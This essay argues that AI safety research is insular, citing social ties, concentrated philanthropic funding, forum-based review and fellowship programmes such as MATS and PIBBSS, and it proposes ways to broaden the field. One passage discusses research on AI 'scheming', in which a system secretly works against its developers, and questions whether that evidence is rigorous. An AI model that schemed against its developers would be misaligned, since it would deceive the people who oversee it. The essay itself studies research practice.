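A person who works on AI safety in Berkeley or London may have a flatmate at an AI company, a partner at a nonprofit and a friend who assesses grant applications. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes such ties as common in the field and argues that they let a few ideas dominate. People are reluctant to call a friend's research agenda hopeless, especially if that friend might review their next grant application.

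Close ties also save a great deal of time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. This approach is sensible for any one team, but when every team follows it, capable people with no contacts keep losing to people the field has already accepted.

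Programmes are a direct cause of this kind of uniformity because part of their purpose is to connect researchers. Many MATS alumni met research collaborators through the programme. But a fellowship also gives contacts to people who had none, so it can enlarge the network as well as make it denser. Which effect is stronger depends on whom it admits. A student from a campus without a group gains far more from a shared office than someone who already lives with alignment researchers.

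Employers can limit variety in a less visible way. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked draft papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A fellow in a company's stream might never hear of the projects researchers there had decided not to propose. One respondent to the 2026 leaders' survey thought most existing fellowships acted as internship programmes for the labs. The respondent was fine with this but wanted more effort to go into experienced people who could lead their own organisations.

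Coefficient Giving has the widest reach of any funder. According to Transformer, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, and a small number of funders with ties to effective altruism support training programmes such as MATS and ARENA. The programmes inherited this concentration of funding from a period when few others would pay for alignment research, and most now depend on these funders.

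Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. This is some evidence that people it funds can criticise the field in public. It is much weaker evidence that a research group could reject the funder's priorities and keep its grant, because the article mainly criticises how the field works and doesn't argue that the funder should stop caring about advanced AI.

One reader of Transformer's article thought most of the criticism was a few years out of date. The reader pointed out that companies, governments, start-ups, nonprofits and universities now all do safety research, and that training organisations recruit outside the old circles, for example through BlueDot Impact's LinkedIn adverts. This is a fair point about institutions and backgrounds, but it is less convincing about beliefs because everyone who responds to the advert takes the same course.

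### Peer review and the chimpanzee comparison

Much alignment research first appears on forums or as unreviewed papers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when new models appear so often. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has heard other reasons from researchers outside universities. Some say they already work with everyone they want to reach, while others don't know how to write a machine learning paper or are too busy to write one.

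The first of those explanations is the most worrying, because outsiders are the most likely to notice a group's shared assumptions. On LessWrong, moderators check every newcomer's first contribution, and users' votes make posts more or less visible. This filters out careless work, and the comments are often faster and more detailed than a conference review. But most of the voters already belong to the community.

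Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for independent checking in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited a replication, an outside audit or another team's attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone, and because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing an independent check could be as high as 28%. The measure is also harsh on new papers, which come out before anyone has had time to replicate them. Counting replications of the same papers two years later would be fairer.

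Research on ape language shows how a small group of enthusiasts can misread its own results. In the 1970s, several teams reported that chimpanzees they had taught to sign could form something like sentences. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed videotapes of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he concluded that it had mostly been copying or responding to its teachers. The researchers cared about the animals and wanted them to succeed, so it was easy to remember the impressive signs and forget the rest.

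Transformer quotes a team of researchers who fear that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, could repeat this. A small, overlapping group of authors has written most of these papers. Many of them already believed that highly capable AI was near, so they may be inclined to see scheming in an ambiguous transcript. The team wants stricter evidence because it takes scheming seriously.

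The comparison is a useful warning about method, but it doesn't show that the results on scheming are wrong. Researchers can run the same test on a language model thousands of times, change one sentence of the instructions and let a rival team repeat the experiment, whereas Terrace had one chimpanzee and a limited amount of tape. If researchers don't use these advantages, and report one alarming conversation without saying how many ordinary ones came before it, their study has the same weakness as the early work with apes.

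Some defenders of the field reply that academia would do no better. One reader of Transformer's article complained that grant committees reward small, predictable steps, and another doubted that universities would do better in a fair comparison. The history of Ahmed's paper gives this reply some support. It appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday for papers on AI and power, several of which had been hard to publish elsewhere. Jacob Metcalf, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had often objected to the papers' negative tone or told the authors not to name power (*Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, 2024). So the contributors reviewed one another's work.

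Critics of an insular field thus ended up with a rather insular form of review, much as alignment researchers had, because both groups thought the usual reviewers wouldn't judge their work fairly. Both may have been right, but each would still learn more from one competent critic in the other group than from several friends.

Fellowships are well placed to supply some of the missing checks. Newcomers often learn a method by reproducing a published result, and they have less to lose than the original researchers if the result fails. MATS could let a few fellows in each round spend their first month trying to refute a well-known finding from another stream, and count the outcome as a publication whether or not the finding holds up.

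### Programmes built to widen the field

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, runs a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines. Its original name stood for "Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems", which reflects the idea that people who study brains, evolution or institutions may know things about intelligent systems that computer scientists don't.

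Such a fellowship clearly changes who enters the field, but it changes the field's methods only if fellows keep using the methods they brought. A neuroscientist who spends the summer learning standard interpretability tools and then joins an interpretability team adds to the variety of backgrounds in the field but makes its research slightly more uniform. Giving each fellow a second mentor from their original discipline would make this less likely. A year later, the programme could count how many alumni still used a method from their original discipline, and how many people trained in machine learning had adopted one of those methods. The second count would be a better measure of the programme's effect on the research agenda than the share of alumni who found safety jobs.

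Residencies for established academics work differently, because a professor usually returns to a university and may supervise students there for decades. In one precedent, the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried backed until FTX collapsed in 2022, paid for some computer science professors to take a term off teaching and do safety research. Ahmed told Hendrix that some of them saw this as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the beliefs behind it.

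Ahmed meant this as a warning about funders with an ideological project, but a programme that wants a wider range of beliefs should be pleased when academics take its money without adopting its worldview. The professors seem to have changed their topic but kept their opinions, which is roughly the opposite of what people fear from a reading group. The money still influenced their choice of topic, and the funder's sudden collapse shows the danger of depending on one source.

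Lack of money may be a greater obstacle than academics' reluctance. A reader of Transformer's article wrote that the UK's AI Security Institute had made a big push to involve traditional academics, including £15 million in grants, and could afford only half the projects it wanted to fund. If that is right, academics would quickly take up more residencies and grants.

Bringing in academics doesn't guarantee new methods. Student demand has already led some language researchers at universities to take up mechanistic interpretability, so the alignment field can influence academics too. A residency would add more variety if visitors brought their own research question and the host agreed not to replace it.

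Accepting a wider range of topics has the most visible results. SPAR, for example, gained biosecurity projects as soon as it began to accept them. Adding a topic is easy and quickly attracts mentors who otherwise had nowhere to apply. But SPAR's projects must still address catastrophic risks, so adding topics broadens the range of subjects much more than the range of beliefs.

Bringing safety and ethics researchers together could broaden both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with problems the two fields share, without first settling their philosophical differences. Roytburg and Miller suggest conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, and tests that check both whether a model resists misuse and whether it treats groups of people fairly. The simplest version in a fellowship would be one project with two mentors, such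 as an interpretability researcher and an ethics researcher supervising a fellow who examines why a model gives worse advice to some users than to others. The fellow would learn to study the model's internals and to interview the users who received worse advice.

Programmes also need people who disagree with their main assumptions. MATS already accepts some mentors for the variety they add. One commenter on the leaders' survey proposed judging such efforts more strictly, by whether the organisers invite the biggest critics of the consensus from each camp, such as MIRI, academic machine learning and the movement to pause AI development. A fellowship could do this by asking each of those critics to spend a day with its fellows in the second week, while the fellows can still change their projects.
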